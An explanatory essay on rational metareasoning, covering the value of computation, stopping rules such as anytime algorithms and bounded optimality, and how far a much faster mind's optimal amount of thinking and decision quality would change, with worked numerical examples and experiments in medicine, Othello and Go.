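# When extra thinking stops paying: the value of computation and minds with vast thinking time

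## What is the value of a computation?

Metareasoning is reasoning about one's own reasoning to decide which calculations to do and when to stop and act. Statisticians, decision analysts and researchers in artificial intelligence built a rational theory of it between the 1960s and the 1990s. In that theory, a computation is any internal operation that can change a reasoner's estimates without a new observation of the world, such as simulating one outcome or deriving one more line of a proof. Each computation is an action that takes time, and using time usually involves some loss. A computation is therefore worth doing only if the reasoner expects it to improve the eventual decision by more than that loss. The value of the computation is the expected improvement minus the loss.

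Suppose a company can sign only one of two contracts. The safe contract pays 50 for certain. The risky one pays 100 if a new machine works and nothing if it fails. The company's engineers estimate a 45% chance that it will work, so the risky contract is worth 45 on average. If the company had to sign now, it would choose the safe contract. But the engineers have the machine's design data and a computer model, and they could run one simulation first. They know the model well enough to predict that the run will change their estimate of the risky contract's value to either 60 or 30, with equal chance.

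If the simulation returns 60, the company switches to the risky contract and expects 60. If it returns 30, the company keeps the safe contract and gets 50. The average of 60 and 50 is 55, which is 5 more than the company gets by signing the safe contract at once, so the simulation is worth 5 before its cost. If running it costs 2 in delay and computer time, the net gain is 3. If it costs 6, the company should sign the safe contract without running it.

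Now suppose the only simulation available is a cruder one that can move the estimate only to 48 or 42. The engineers would learn something from it, but the company would sign the safe contract after either result, so the run is worth nothing and any money spent on it would be wasted.

In both cases the possible new estimates (60 and 30, or 48 and 42) average 45, the same as the old one. They must, because if the engineers expected the run to raise their estimate on average, they should have raised it already. Thinking is therefore valuable because it might change the reasoner's choice, not because it makes an option look better on average. Either good or bad news can change the choice. If the risky contract had started at 55, a run that could move it to 70 or 40 would also be worth 5, because it might stop the company from signing a poor contract.

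### The formula

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, give this arithmetic a general form. They compare acting now with performing one more computation and then acting. The difference is the value of the computation:

VOC(E) = 𝔼[ maxᵢ μᵢ(s, e) ] − maxᵢ μᵢ(s) − c

E is the thinking step being considered, and e is its result (60 or 30 for the company). The reasoner's current state of knowledge, s, is the list of results from all the steps so far, and (s, e) is that list with the new result added. μᵢ(s) is the value the reasoner expects from option i, given s. maxᵢ is the largest of these values, since the reasoner will take whichever option looks best. 𝔼 is the average over all the results the step could give, each weighted by how likely the reasoner now thinks it is, and c is the cost of the step. For the company, the calculation is 55 − 50 − 2 = 3.

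In the first term, the average is outside the maximum because the company chooses after it sees the result. If it had to commit to one contract before the run, the first term would shrink to the larger of the two averages, which is 50, and the run would be worth nothing. Choosing afterward also means the first two terms together can never be negative, because a reasoner can always ignore the result and do what it was going to do anyway. But this guarantee is only as reliable as the reasoner's beliefs. If a company's model has a bias the engineers don't know about, the company can expect a gain from a simulation and end up worse off for running it.

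One of the formula's two simplifications is that it values a step as if it were the last before acting. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, named this the single-step assumption and used it, but also showed that it does not hold in general, because several steps together can change a choice that no single one of them could. Rules for when to stop thinking have to account for this.

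The other simplification is the single number c. Liu (1999), *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a student's summary, sets out the reasoning behind it from Russell and Wefald's 1991 book, *Do the Right Thing*. The value of ending up in a given state after some thinking and some action is the value of the action in itself, minus the cost of the thinking. That cost could differ from action to action, but Russell and Wefald assume that it doesn't, and that it depends only on how long the thinking takes. That leaves a benefit minus a time cost. Hay and colleagues likewise call their fixed cost per step a simplification, and it fails for some decisions. An hour's delay in choosing a restaurant does about the same harm whatever one chooses, but an hour's delay in deciding whether to call the fire brigade does harm only if there is a fire.

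### Thinking and observing

The engineers' simulation gave them no new facts about the world. Its result followed from the design data and the model, so a textbook ideal reasoner, which sees at once everything its evidence implies, would not have needed it. Real reasoners are uncertain about the result of a calculation until they do it. The theory treats that result the way a statistician treats a sample. Before the run, it is a random quantity that bears on the value of the options.

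*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) works through a hospital case that clearly separates thinking from observing. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. She may be in mild distress or in respiratory failure, and an automated assistant has to recommend for or against a mechanical ventilator. An unnecessary ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a high risk of pneumonia, while untreated respiratory failure could stop her heart. The assistant already has her symptoms but not the probability of failure that they imply. To get it, the program must work the symptoms through a large network of medical probabilities, and the running time of this kind of calculation can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

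The three researchers write φ for the probability that the program would report if it had time to finish. Until then, it has only a range of possible values for φ. Treatment is the better choice when φ is above a threshold, p*. If every plausible value of φ lies above p*, more calculation cannot change the recommendation, and the program should recommend treatment at once. If the range includes values on both sides of p*, more calculation may be worth the delay. Delay harms the patient only if she is in failure, so the expected harm of more thinking depends on φ, which the program is still trying to work out. The researchers also define the expected value of perfect computation, which is the value of having φ immediately, with no loss from computing it.

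Even perfect computation would give the assistant only φ. If φ is 70%, seven in ten patients with these symptoms are in failure, but the assistant still can't tell whether this woman is one of them. Finding out requires a new observation, such as a blood test. A reasoner works under fixed information when it can calculate for as long as it likes but can't make new observations.

The theory of the value of information is older than that of the value of computation. The decision analyst Ronald Howard published "Information Value Theory" in 1966. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from making an observation before choosing. It is calculated in the same way as the value of computation, by taking the average value of the best option after the observation and subtracting the value of the best option now. The lecture notes for *ECE 307*, a University of Illinois course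 on engineering decisions, derive its main properties. An observation that cannot change the decision has no value. Before the cost of observing is subtracted, the value is never negative, and it never exceeds the value of perfect information, which is the expected gain from learning how every option would turn out.

Suppose the company could build the machine and test it before signing. With probability 45% the test succeeds, and the company signs for 100. Otherwise it takes the safe 50. The average is 72.5, compared with 50 without the test, so perfect information is worth 22.5. Suppose also that the simulation extracts all the useful information from the design data. Then perfect computation is worth 5. No amount of thought can gain the remaining 17.5, so the company's information ceiling, the best expected result it can get from the evidence it has, is 55.

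Observing and thinking also differ in the consequences of trying a bad option. Mathematicians study observation by trial with the multi-armed bandit, a model of a gambler who faces several slot machines and can learn about one only by paying to play it. Some of the strongest Go programs of the 2000s used bandit rules to decide which lines of play to simulate, and Hay and colleagues argue that this was a mismatch. Every pull on a bandit has real consequences, which is a good reason to avoid machines that look poor, but simulating a bad move takes no more computer time than simulating a good one. A thinker therefore has no reason to neglect an option just because it currently looks worse. In the company's case, the only contract worth simulating was the one it was about to turn down. The bandit rules also assume an endless run of trials, so they don't specify when to stop and act. The selection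 rules that Hay and colleagues derived from the value of computation did better than the bandit rules, both on simple one-off choices and in Go.

### Where the theory came from

In 1968, James Matheson applied Howard's idea to computation, asking what it is worth to analyse a decision further before making it. The same year, the British statistician I. J. Good independently proposed that a chess program should use the expected benefit of looking further to decide which positions to examine. Good also distinguished Type I rationality, which maximises expected utility (the value of outcomes weighted by their probability) without accounting for the effort involved, from Type II rationality, which maximises it "taking into account deliberation costs". Horvitz and colleagues trace this distinction to a 1952 paper, while others cite one from 1971.

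The idea took hold in artificial intelligence in the 1980s, when researchers trying to build medical advisers that reasoned with probabilities found that exact reasoning took far too long. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, split the value of running a program into two parts: the value of the best action available once the result is in, and the losses from getting the result. These losses include delay and, for example, a doctor's inability to follow the machine's reasoning. The net value of further computation is the gain in the first part minus the increase in the second. A rough method can therefore be better than an exact one that is slow, and Horvitz remarked that limited computing resources can lead even the strictest formalists to admire rules of thumb.

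Russell and Wefald then tested the theory in Othello. Their metareasoning program estimated the utility of each possible search step and carried out the most promising one first. It played against alpha-beta search, the standard method of the time, which works through the tree of moves in a set order and skips branches that cannot affect the choice of move. Both programs used the same formula to judge positions. The metareasoning program won soundly and examined significantly fewer positions. One game is a narrow test, and by then they had rejected their single-step assumption as a general principle. Still, since neither program had better knowledge of the game, theirs played better because it chose more carefully what to think about.

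### The best program for a given machine

Working out which computation is worth most is itself a computation, and it takes time. Russell and Subramanian (1995) point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that choosing the best sequence of thoughts is often harder than solving the problem those thoughts are meant to solve. A reasoner that insisted on finding the exact best sequence before every decision would never decide anything.

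Russell and Subramanian avoid this problem by evaluating whole programs instead of single decisions. A perfectly rational agent, in the sense used in economics and philosophy, always takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it has observed, and does so instantly. No real chess player can do this. A program that would eventually find the best move in any position is easy to write, but they estimate that it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so it would lose on time in a tournament. Bounded optimality means running the best program that the reasoner's hardware and time allow. Formally, if M is the machine, L the set of all programs that run on M, and V(l, M, **E**) the expected utility of running program l on M in the range of situations **E**, then the bounded-optimal program is the l in L that maximizes V. Only a finite number of programs fit on an ordinary computer, so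 at least one must do as well at tournament chess as any other, with the time limit taken into account. Some program can therefore always meet this standard, which isn't true of perfect rationality.

Russell and Subramanian did not claim to know that program for chess. They proved their results for a much simpler setting, which they illustrate with a machine that sorts mail and must read each address before the next letter arrives. The machine has a few decision procedures, each with a running time and a quality. With a known deadline, the best program is the single procedure of highest quality that finishes in time. If the value of a result instead falls by a fixed amount each second, the best program is the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the value lost while it runs. For example, if three procedures with qualities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 need 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the deadline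 is at 6 seconds, the middle one is best. If the machine runs twice as fast, the slowest procedure takes 3.5 seconds and becomes the best. Doubling the speed again does not change the choice, because there is no better procedure to run.

Herbert Simon, the economist who studied the limits of human reasoning, had offered a different answer, which he called satisficing. A satisficer sets an aspiration level in advance and searches until it finds an option that meets it. This is probably a fair description of how people rent flats, but it doesn't tell the reasoner where to set the level. If the company had set the level at 50, it would have signed the safe contract immediately and passed up a simulation worth 5 at a cost of 2. Horvitz objected in 1987 that such methods may fall far short of what a more careful analysis could achieve, especially when the stakes are high. Horvitz's web page *Bounded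 optimality* separates that goal from the heuristic approaches of Simon and of James March, an organisation theorist. The separation is not so clear, because Simon also wrote in 1976 that the overall problem is to find the best decision "net of computational costs", which is very close to Good's Type II rationality.

### Faster minds

A bounded-optimal program is the best one for a particular machine, and the mail sorter example shows that changing the machine's speed can change which program is best. The extreme case of interest is a mind that thinks as people do but enormously faster. Subjective time is time measured by how much thinking a mind does. A mind running 1,000 times faster than a person has 1,000 subjective hours, or about six weeks of nonstop thought, in one clock hour, and nearly three subjective years in a day. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom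 uses the term speed superintelligence for a system that can do whatever a human mind can do, only much faster. Such a system need not have deeper insight than a person, and Bostrom has a separate category for minds that are better in quality.

He also has a separate category, collective superintelligence, for systems whose power comes from many smaller minds working together. A thousand copies of a person at ordinary speed do 1,000 hours of thinking per clock hour, as much as one mind running 1,000 times faster. But in the formula each thinking step starts from s, the results so far, and the most valuable next step often depends on what the last one showed. The fast mind can take a thousand steps in a row, choosing each based on the results of those before it. If the copies all start at once, they start from the same s, and none can get further than an hour's thought allows without waiting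 for the others' results. Copies do well on work that splits into independent pieces, such as a thousand separate runs of the engineers' model, but gain little on a long proof in which every line needs the one before.

For the single fast mind, the speed-up reduces c. In nearly every example above, c is mostly delay, and one more step barely delays a mind that fits weeks of thought into an hour. A step then looks worth taking if it has even a slight chance of changing the choice. Speed doesn't affect the other two terms, which depend only on the mind's estimates and on how further thought could change them. When information is fixed, that thought can use only the evidence the mind already has.

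## When does the theory say to stop thinking?

The formula for the value of a computation covers one more step of thought followed by action. But a reasoner with plenty of time can take many steps, and some are worth taking only because of what they might lead to. Hay and colleagues therefore treat the whole process of thinking as a single problem, which they call the metalevel decision problem. It is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of repeated choices whose results depend partly on chance.

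The reasoner starts with no results. At each step it can perform a computation, which costs c and adds one result to its list, or it can stop, take the option with the highest expected value given the results so far, and receive that value. The list of results is the state of the process. The reasoner can't know what the next computation will return, but its current beliefs assign a probability to each possible result, and so to each possible next state. Nothing happens in the outside world until the reasoner stops.

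A policy assigns an action to every possible list of results. Its value is

V = 𝔼[ maxᵢ μᵢ(S) − cN ]

where N is the number of computations before stopping and S is the list of results at that point. N is random because the moment of stopping depends on what the computations return. The optimal policy is the one with the highest value. A deadline fits into the same scheme if the state also includes the time already used.

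### A safe option and a risky plan

Suppose a reasoner must choose between a safe option worth 0.5 and a risky plan worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The reasoner's model implies a success rate for the plan, but the model is too complicated to solve directly, so the reasoner can only run it. Each run plays the plan out once, with random values for whatever the model leaves to chance, and ends in success or failure. Before the first run, the reasoner considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each run reduces the final value by c, which is 0.001 here. Like the company's simulation of the new machine, the runs work out what the model already implies, without adding facts about the world.

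After n runs with s successes, the reasoner estimates the success rate as (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is 1/2 before any run, 2/3 after one success and 1/3 after one failure. The first run is clearly worth doing. If it succeeds, the reasoner switches to the plan and expects 0.667, and if it fails, the reasoner keeps the safe 0.5. The average is 0.583, a gain of 0.083 before subtracting 0.001 for the run.

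If the reasoner could run the model forever, it would learn the success rate exactly. Half the time the rate would be below 0.5, and the reasoner would take the safe option, which pays 0.5. The other half of the time the rate would average 0.75, and it would choose the plan. Its average payoff would be 0.625, which is the information ceiling in this example. If the reasoner instead knew in advance whether the plan would succeed, it would collect 1 half the time and 0.5 the other half, for an average of 0.75. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.25, and unlimited free thinking is worth 0.125.

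### How long an optimal reasoner thinks on average

In their Theorem 5, Hay and colleagues prove that an optimal reasoner's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation:

𝔼[N] ≤ ( 𝔼[maxᵢ Uᵢ] − maxᵢ μᵢ ) / c

Here Uᵢ is the actual value of option i. The reasoner can always stop at once and get maxᵢ μᵢ, so the optimal policy must be worth at least that much. Thinking can't leave the reasoner better placed than knowing how every option will turn out, so the optimal policy is worth at most 𝔼[maxᵢ Uᵢ] minus the expected cost of its computations, c𝔼[N]. That expected cost therefore can't exceed 𝔼[maxᵢ Uᵢ] − maxᵢ μᵢ.

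In the example, the limit is 0.25/0.001, or 250 runs. Runs of the model can reveal the success rate but not the outcome, so we can use the information ceiling in place of perfect information, which lowers the limit to 0.125/0.001, or 125 runs. Both limits are higher than necessary, as the example will show.

Hay and colleagues also write in their introduction that an optimal policy can "compute forever", which seems to contradict the theorem. They have in mind a variant of the example in which the plan's success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Each simulated success doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each failure halves them, so only the difference between the two counts matters. At a cost of 0.005 a run, for instance, the optimal policy is to continue until one count leads the other by two. If successes and failures kept alternating, neither count would get two ahead,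 and the reasoner would never stop.

But that would require every pair of runs to cancel out. The chance that a pair cancels out is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. (The 1/3 printed for this chance seems to be a slip, but the argument works with either number.) The chance that the reasoner is still thinking after 20 runs is (4/9)¹⁰, about 3 in 10,000, and it stops after 3.6 runs on average. So no number of runs guarantees that the reasoner will have stopped, but the probability that it never stops is zero. A policy with a nonzero chance of going on forever would have an infinite expected cost, so stopping immediately would be better.

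### Why looking one step ahead stops too early

An optimal policy can be hard to find. A much simpler policy is to apply the formula for a single computation at every state, perform the most valuable next step if its expected gain exceeds c, and otherwise stop. Hay and colleagues call this the myopic policy. It turns Russell and Wefald's single-step assumption into a stopping rule.

A reasoner that follows the one-step rule never thinks for too long, so it can err only by stopping too soon. If doing one more computation and then acting is better than acting now, an optimal reasoner would not act now either, because it has that better option. Hay and colleagues state this as their Theorem 7.

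The example shows how large the mistakes can be. Suppose the first run succeeds, so that the plan looks worth 0.667. A second run would raise the estimate to 0.75 or lower it to exactly 0.5, which only ties with the safe option. Neither result would give the reasoner a reason to switch, so the second run is worth nothing by itself and the one-step rule stops. But two more runs can change the choice:

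| Next two runs | Probability | New estimate | Best choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 1/2 | 0.8 | Plan | 0.8 |
| One succeeds | 1/3 | 0.6 | Plan | 0.6 |
| Both fail | 1/6 | 0.4 | Safe option | 0.5 |

The average payoff rises from 0.667 to 0.683. If the first run succeeds, the second can no longer change the choice, so the reasoner skips it and does 1.33 runs on average. Those runs take about 0.0013 off the 0.0167 gain.

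Much the same happens if the first run fails. The one-step rule therefore stops after one run, whatever the result and however little a run costs, and earns 0.582 after costs.

Hay and colleagues saw the same weakness in a larger test with 25 risky options, over 1,000 trials at each of a wide range of costs. They measured regret, which is the gap in payoff between the best option and the chosen one, plus the cost of the runs. The one-step rule's regret stopped improving because the rule soon reached states where no single run could change the choice. A second rule, called blinkered, considers any number of further runs, but only of one option at a time. It did significantly better than every other rule they tried. With a single risky plan, as in the example, the blinkered rule is optimal.

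With more options, the blinkered rule can go wrong because the best next step may depend on all the options together. In an example from Hay and colleagues, option A is worth −1.5 or 1.5, option B is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the reasoner already knows the value of option C. Finding out the value of A or B reduces the payoff by 0.2. If C is very poor, the reasoner should start by examining A, because B is good enough to fall back on. If C is worth 1, it becomes the fallback, and the reasoner should start with B. Scoring each option separately could not produce this reversal.

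The one-step value is still useful as a lower limit on a computation's true value, and the value of perfect information is an upper limit. After the first success in the example, those limits are 0 and 0.167. Griffiths, Lieder and colleagues consider exact optimal selection of computations intractable in general, so their method learns from practice to estimate where the true value lies between the limits.

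### A cap on the number of runs

The one-step rule also helps to prove an upper limit on how long an optimal reasoner can think. After n runs, one more success raises an estimate of μ by (1 − μ)/(n + 3), and one more failure lowers it by μ/(n + 3). The more runs the reasoner has done, the less the next one can move the estimate. A run is worth most when the estimate equals the safe payoff, λ, because then even a small change in the estimate can change which option looks better. The expected gain is then λ(1 − λ)/(n + 3).

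With a safe payoff of 0.5, this is 0.25/(n + 3), which falls to 0.001, the cost of a run, at n = 247. From then on, no single run is worth its cost, whatever the results have been.

That alone would not justify stopping. After one success, a single run was also worth nothing, but continuing was still the better choice because the next run could lead to a state in which a further run was worth a lot. From run 247 on, no such states remain. Hay and colleagues prove in their Theorem 9 that if the one-step rule stops in the current state and in every state that could follow it, the optimal policy stops too. This is because the last computation in any plan for further thought gains too little to justify running it, so dropping it improves the plan. The same is then true of the computation before it, and so on until none remain.

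This gives Theorem 10. In the example, an optimal reasoner performs at most λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 runs, which is never more than 1/(4c) − 3. At c = 0.001, the cap is 247. The cap applies to every possible sequence of results, not only to the average like the limit in Theorem 5. It also makes the optimal policy computable, because there are only about 31,000 combinations of successes and failures with no more than 247 runs. A computer can work backward through them from the last run to the first, comparing the value of stopping with the value of continuing.

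Hay and colleagues prove that in any state, there is a range of safe payoffs for which more thinking is worthwhile, and that the reasoner should stop outside it. If the safe option in the example had a payoff of 0.96, the plan would be better only if its success rate exceeded 0.96. There is a 4% chance of that, and the plan's average advantage would then be 0.02, so even learning the rate exactly would be worth only 0.0008. That is less than the payoff lost by doing one run, so the reasoner should take the safe option without thinking. It is as uncertain about the plan as it was in the original example, but that uncertainty now matters little to the choice.

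### Stopping by the slope

Finding an optimal policy requires the probability of every result of every computation, which a designer seldom knows. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) proposed describing a whole program by a curve, called a performance profile, that shows how good its answer is after each amount of time. In their example, a robot beside a conveyor belt must classify objects that appear from behind a partition at irregular intervals, each before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly, but the time available varies.

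They coined the term anytime algorithm for a program that suits such work. Someone can interrupt it at any moment and get an answer, its answers improve in a regular way with time, and it can pause and resume with almost no overhead. Many ordinary methods already fit, including numerical methods that refine an approximation step by step and game programs that search one move deeper at a time. A program that returns nothing until it finishes has a profile with one jump, as each of the mail sorter's procedures did.

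The most useful profiles for deciding when to stop show diminishing returns, where each further unit of thinking improves the decision by less than the unit before. The reasoner should continue while the next unit gains more than the delay loses, and stop when the two are equal, because any thinking after that loses more than it gains. Dean and Boddy work this out for a robot that wants to minimise the total time it spends planning and acting. It should stop planning once another second of planning saves less than a second of action. When several problems share a processor, the robot gives each slice of time to the problem whose profile is steepest.

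In the example, the profile gives the expected payoff if the reasoner commits in advance to a fixed number of runs:

| Runs | Expected payoff | After costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.583 | 0.582 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.597 |
| 5 | 0.607 | 0.602 |
| 7 | 0.611 | 0.604 |
| 9 | 0.614 | 0.605 |
| 11 | 0.615 | 0.604 |
| No limit | 0.625 | – |

The table leaves out even numbers because an even-numbered run never adds anything. Two runs are worth the same as one, and four the same as three. The one-step rule fails because it stops after the first run, when the next would add nothing, even though two more would help. When runs are added in pairs, returns diminish smoothly and the slope rule works. Going from seven runs to nine adds 0.0025, which is more than the 0.002 deducted for two more runs, but going from nine to eleven adds only 0.0017, so the best fixed number is nine.

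A profile describes average progress, but a reasoner can also monitor its own calculation as it runs. With nine runs planned, the remaining runs cannot change the choice once one side reaches five. Stopping there gives exactly the same payoff with an average of 6.5 runs instead of nine, which raises the result after costs to 0.607. *Monitoring the progress of anytime problem-solving* (1996) presents a general method for this kind of monitoring. The method accounts for how much the program's performance varies, how well the monitor can judge the quality of the current answer, and the cost of monitoring. In the example, monitoring only requires counting.

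This simple rule also shows that an optimal reasoner rarely comes near the cap of 247 runs. The optimal policy must be worth at least 0.607, and it cannot be worth more than 0.625 minus the cost of its runs. Those runs therefore cost at most 0.018 on average, which means fewer than 18 runs. Very long calculations happen only when successes and failures stay almost level, and the plan is then worth nearly the same as the safe option.

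By the mid-1990s, researchers were building systems from several anytime programs, in which one program might work on another's output. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveyed the problem of managing these systems, which are used where computing the best possible answer is infeasible or not worth the expense.

More thinking does not always improve the answer. Dean and Boddy consider a robot that reads its sensors once and then reasons from those readings while its surroundings change. The longer it thinks, the older its data are when it acts, so the value of its answer can eventually fall even with no separate penalty for thinking time.

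### Tests in medicine and games

Horvitz and colleagues tried a stopping rule of this kind on the ventilator decision. The program had to calculate φ, the probability of respiratory failure given the patient's symptoms, from a medical network of 37 connected variables. The connections formed loops, which made an exact answer slow to compute. The researchers broke the loops by fixing the values of a few variables and solving the network separately for each combination of values. One choice of five variables produced 144 smaller problems. The program solved the most informative ones first and calculated the highest and lowest values φ could still take with the rest unsolved.

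On a computer of the time, each of these problems took 12 seconds, and the gap between the highest and lowest values halved about every 36 seconds. After 72 seconds the gap was about 0.25. Solving all 144 problems would have taken almost half an hour.

The program did not need to wait that long, because it only had to determine whether φ was above or below the treatment threshold. Suppose φ was 0.7 and treatment was the better choice above 0.4. Once the gap was narrower than 0.3, the whole range would lie above the threshold and the choice would be settled. At this rate, that would take about a minute.

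The program could also stop before it had settled the question. To decide whether to continue, it treated every value of φ within the current range as equally likely, predicted how far the range would shrink in the next interval, and averaged the value of the best decision over the places where the new range might fall. It then subtracted the harm of waiting, and stopped when the result was no longer positive. The threshold also rose as the program thought. Late treatment helps a patient in failure less, so the program had to be more certain of failure before recommending a ventilator.

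In the cases Horvitz and colleagues tried, the calculation could cross the threshold well before it finished, and it provided much of the value of perfect computation long before the end. They called these results preliminary. The cases came from one network, usually with a single piece of evidence about the patient, and the values placed on the outcomes were estimates.

*Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 1990) describes a refined version of the Othello program that Russell and Wefald had built. The program still took the most valuable search step first, and it made its move when no step had a positive net value. The earlier version had to examine all the replies to a position at once, while this one could examine a single reply and then reconsider whether to go on. Russell set the penalty for time spent searching so that the program would play at least as well as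 alpha-beta search. Against alpha-beta looking six moves ahead, it won six games to two and examined about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games are weak evidence of which player was stronger, but the difference in the amount of search is too large to be chance. However, the position counts leave out the time the program spent choosing which positions to examine.

Hay and colleagues tested their rule in Go by modifying Pachi, one of the strongest programs available. They compared it with UCT, the standard rule derived from bandit theory, on a small 9×9 board, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. Both versions chose each move by simulating thousands of games to the end. The new rule estimated an upper limit on how much further simulations of each possible move could improve the choice. When even the highest of these limits fell below a fixed threshold, it stopped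 and saved the unused simulations for later moves. The threshold accounted for how much a simulation could help later in the game, rather than for delay, and the researchers set it by trial.

With 10,000 simulations per move, the new rule won 64% of its games against UCT. Its advantage was largest at medium budgets. When simulations were scarce, stopping early led to poor moves, and when they were plentiful, the simulations this saved added little to later decisions. Hay and colleagues used their rule only to choose among the immediately available moves and left UCT to explore the positions beyond them. UCT was a strong player but not Pachi's strongest setting.

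In *Principles of Metalevel Control*, Nicholas Hay later tried learning the rule instead of deriving it. He used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program by trial and reward, to improve how UCT chose its computations in the board game Hex. The learned rules beat UCT when the number of computations was small.

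## What changes when thinking becomes a million times faster?

A mind that thinks a million times faster than a person has about 114 subjective years in one clock hour, and more than eleven subjective days in one second. The speedup matters only because it lowers c, the utility lost by taking one thinking step. How much such a mind should think, and how much better it will choose, depends on how far c falls and how its returns to thinking diminish.

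### Delay, energy and hardware

The cost of a step has two parts. One is delay: the step takes some time t, and each second of waiting loses an amount d. The other, k, is the price of the energy the step uses and of the hardware it occupies. A mind running s times faster finishes each step in t/s seconds, so

c(s) = d·t/s + k

As s grows, the delay approaches zero and c approaches k. In the contract example, the company's simulation cost 2 in delay and computer time. If 1.5 of that was delay, an enormously faster computer would cut the cost to about 0.5, but never below it. The cruder simulation would not be worth running at any speed.

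Speed can even raise k, because engineers often make a program faster by splitting its work among many processors, which wastes some of the work. *Useful data*, published by the developers of the leading chess program Stockfish, reports measurements of this waste. With 64 threads (parallel streams of calculation), Stockfish had to examine about twice as many positions to play as well as it did with one, so each useful step took about twice the computation. The waste shrank as the searches grew longer. The developers extrapolate that more than 300 threads could work at 80% efficiency or better in the longest tournament games.

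### The example with cheaper runs

In the example of the last section, a reasoner chooses between a safe option worth 0.5 and a plan with an unknown success rate, which it can simulate at a cost of 0.001 per run. Suppose that it commits in advance to an odd number of runs, n. Because it started with every success rate equally likely, every number of successes from 0 to n is equally likely too. It chooses the plan if more than half the runs succeed. With s successes, the plan is then worth (s + 1)/(n + 2), which beats the safe option by (2s − n)/(2(n + 2)). Averaging over all the possible results gives the expected gain over the safe option:

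(n + 1) / (8(n + 2))

The gain is 0.083 for one run and 0.1 for three. As the number of runs grows, the gain approaches 0.125 and the total payoff approaches the information ceiling of 0.625.

The shortfall from that ceiling is 1/(8(n + 2)), so the payoff after costs is

0.625 − 1/(8(n + 2)) − cn

The best n is the odd number near 1/√(8c) − 2. The table assumes that the whole cost is delay, so greater speed can reduce it without limit.

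| Speed-up | Cost of a run | Best number of runs | Payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 9 | 0.6046 |
| 100 | 0.00001 | 109 | 0.6228 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000001 | about 1,115 | 0.6248 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000000001 | about 11,180 | 0.62498 |

The million-fold speed-up multiplies the number of runs by a little over 1,000 and adds 0.02 to the payoff. Nearly nine-tenths of that improvement comes from the first hundredfold speed-up. The fast reasoner also decides about 800 times faster, because its 11,180 runs together take about a hundredth of the time that one run used to take.

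The limits that Hay and colleagues proved allow far more thinking than this. When thinking is a million times faster, their cap on the number of runs rises from 247 to almost 250 million. But the argument that limited the optimal reasoner to fewer than 18 runs on average now limits it to about 22,400.

Now suppose a tenth of the original cost was energy and hardware, which extra speed doesn't reduce. A run then costs at least 0.0001, however fast the reasoner becomes, so the best number of runs never exceeds 33 and the payoff never exceeds 0.618. A hundredfold speed-up brings the payoff within 0.0003 of that limit, so the remaining factor of 10,000 adds almost nothing.

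### How much more thinking a speed-up justifies

The example belongs to a family of cases in which the shortfall from the ceiling after n steps is A/nᵇ, where A sets its size and b sets how quickly it falls. The reasoner loses this shortfall plus cn, the cost of its thinking. The total loss is smallest at

n* = (bA/c)^(1/(1+b))

If the only downside of thinking longer is delay, thinking s times faster multiplies the best amount of thinking by s^(1/(1+b)). It divides both the total loss and the clock time spent on the decision by s^(b/(1+b)).

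In the example, b is 1 for large n. The typical error in an estimate from n random runs shrinks as 1/√n. The reasoner is likely to choose wrongly only if the plan's true success rate is within about 1/√n of the safe payoff, and a wrong choice then loses only about 1/√n. The expected loss, the chance of a mistake times its size, is therefore proportional to 1/n. If the reasoner instead had to state the success rate and were penalized in proportion to its error, every error would add to the loss and b would be 1/2.

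Some questions can be settled much faster. In the variant where the plan's success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, each one-run increase in the lead halves the odds of a mistake. If each run reduces the payoff by a millionth of the earlier 0.005, the reasoner should wait for a lead of 23 instead of two, which takes about 69 runs on average instead of 3.6. The net payoff rises from 0.532 to 0.583, and slightly faster or slower thinking would hardly change it.

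Logarithmic returns are the other extreme. Each doubling of thought adds the same benefit, and the total has no upper limit. If the benefit of n steps is a·ln(n) and each step takes time worth c, the best n is a/c, so a speed-up of s justifies s times as much thinking. The reasoner then takes as long by the clock as before and gains a·ln(s), or about 13.8a for a million-fold speed-up.

| Returns to thinking | Extra thinking justified by a million-fold speed-up | Clock time on the decision | Effect on the result |
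|---|---|---|---|
| The 1/3-or-2/3 variant | about 19 times | falls about 52,000-fold | loss almost vanishes |
| Shortfall A/n² | 100 times | falls 10,000-fold | loss falls 10,000-fold |
| Shortfall A/n | 1,000 times | falls 1,000-fold | loss falls 1,000-fold |
| Shortfall A/√n | 10,000 times | falls 100-fold | loss falls 100-fold |
| Logarithmic | 1,000,000 times | unchanged | gain of a fixed amount |

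So the more slowly returns diminish, the more of its speed a mind should use to think longer rather than to decide sooner. A fixed price for energy and hardware limits all of these cases the same way it limited the example.

### Problems that grow exponentially

Logarithmic returns are common where each extra unit of quality multiplies the work. A middlegame chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every sequence of moves does about 35 times as much work to look one half-move (one player's turn) further ahead. Since 35⁴ is about 1.5 million, a million-fold speed-up lets the program look almost four half-moves further ahead in the same time. In Go, with some 200 options a turn, the gain is two or three half-moves.

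An attacker who tries every possible encryption key needs twice as many tries for each bit added to the key's length, so a million-fold speed-up lets the attacker break keys about 20 bits longer in the same time. If the attacker could search all 60-bit keys in a day before, they can now search all 80-bit keys in a day. Searching all 128-bit keys would still take about 770 billion years.

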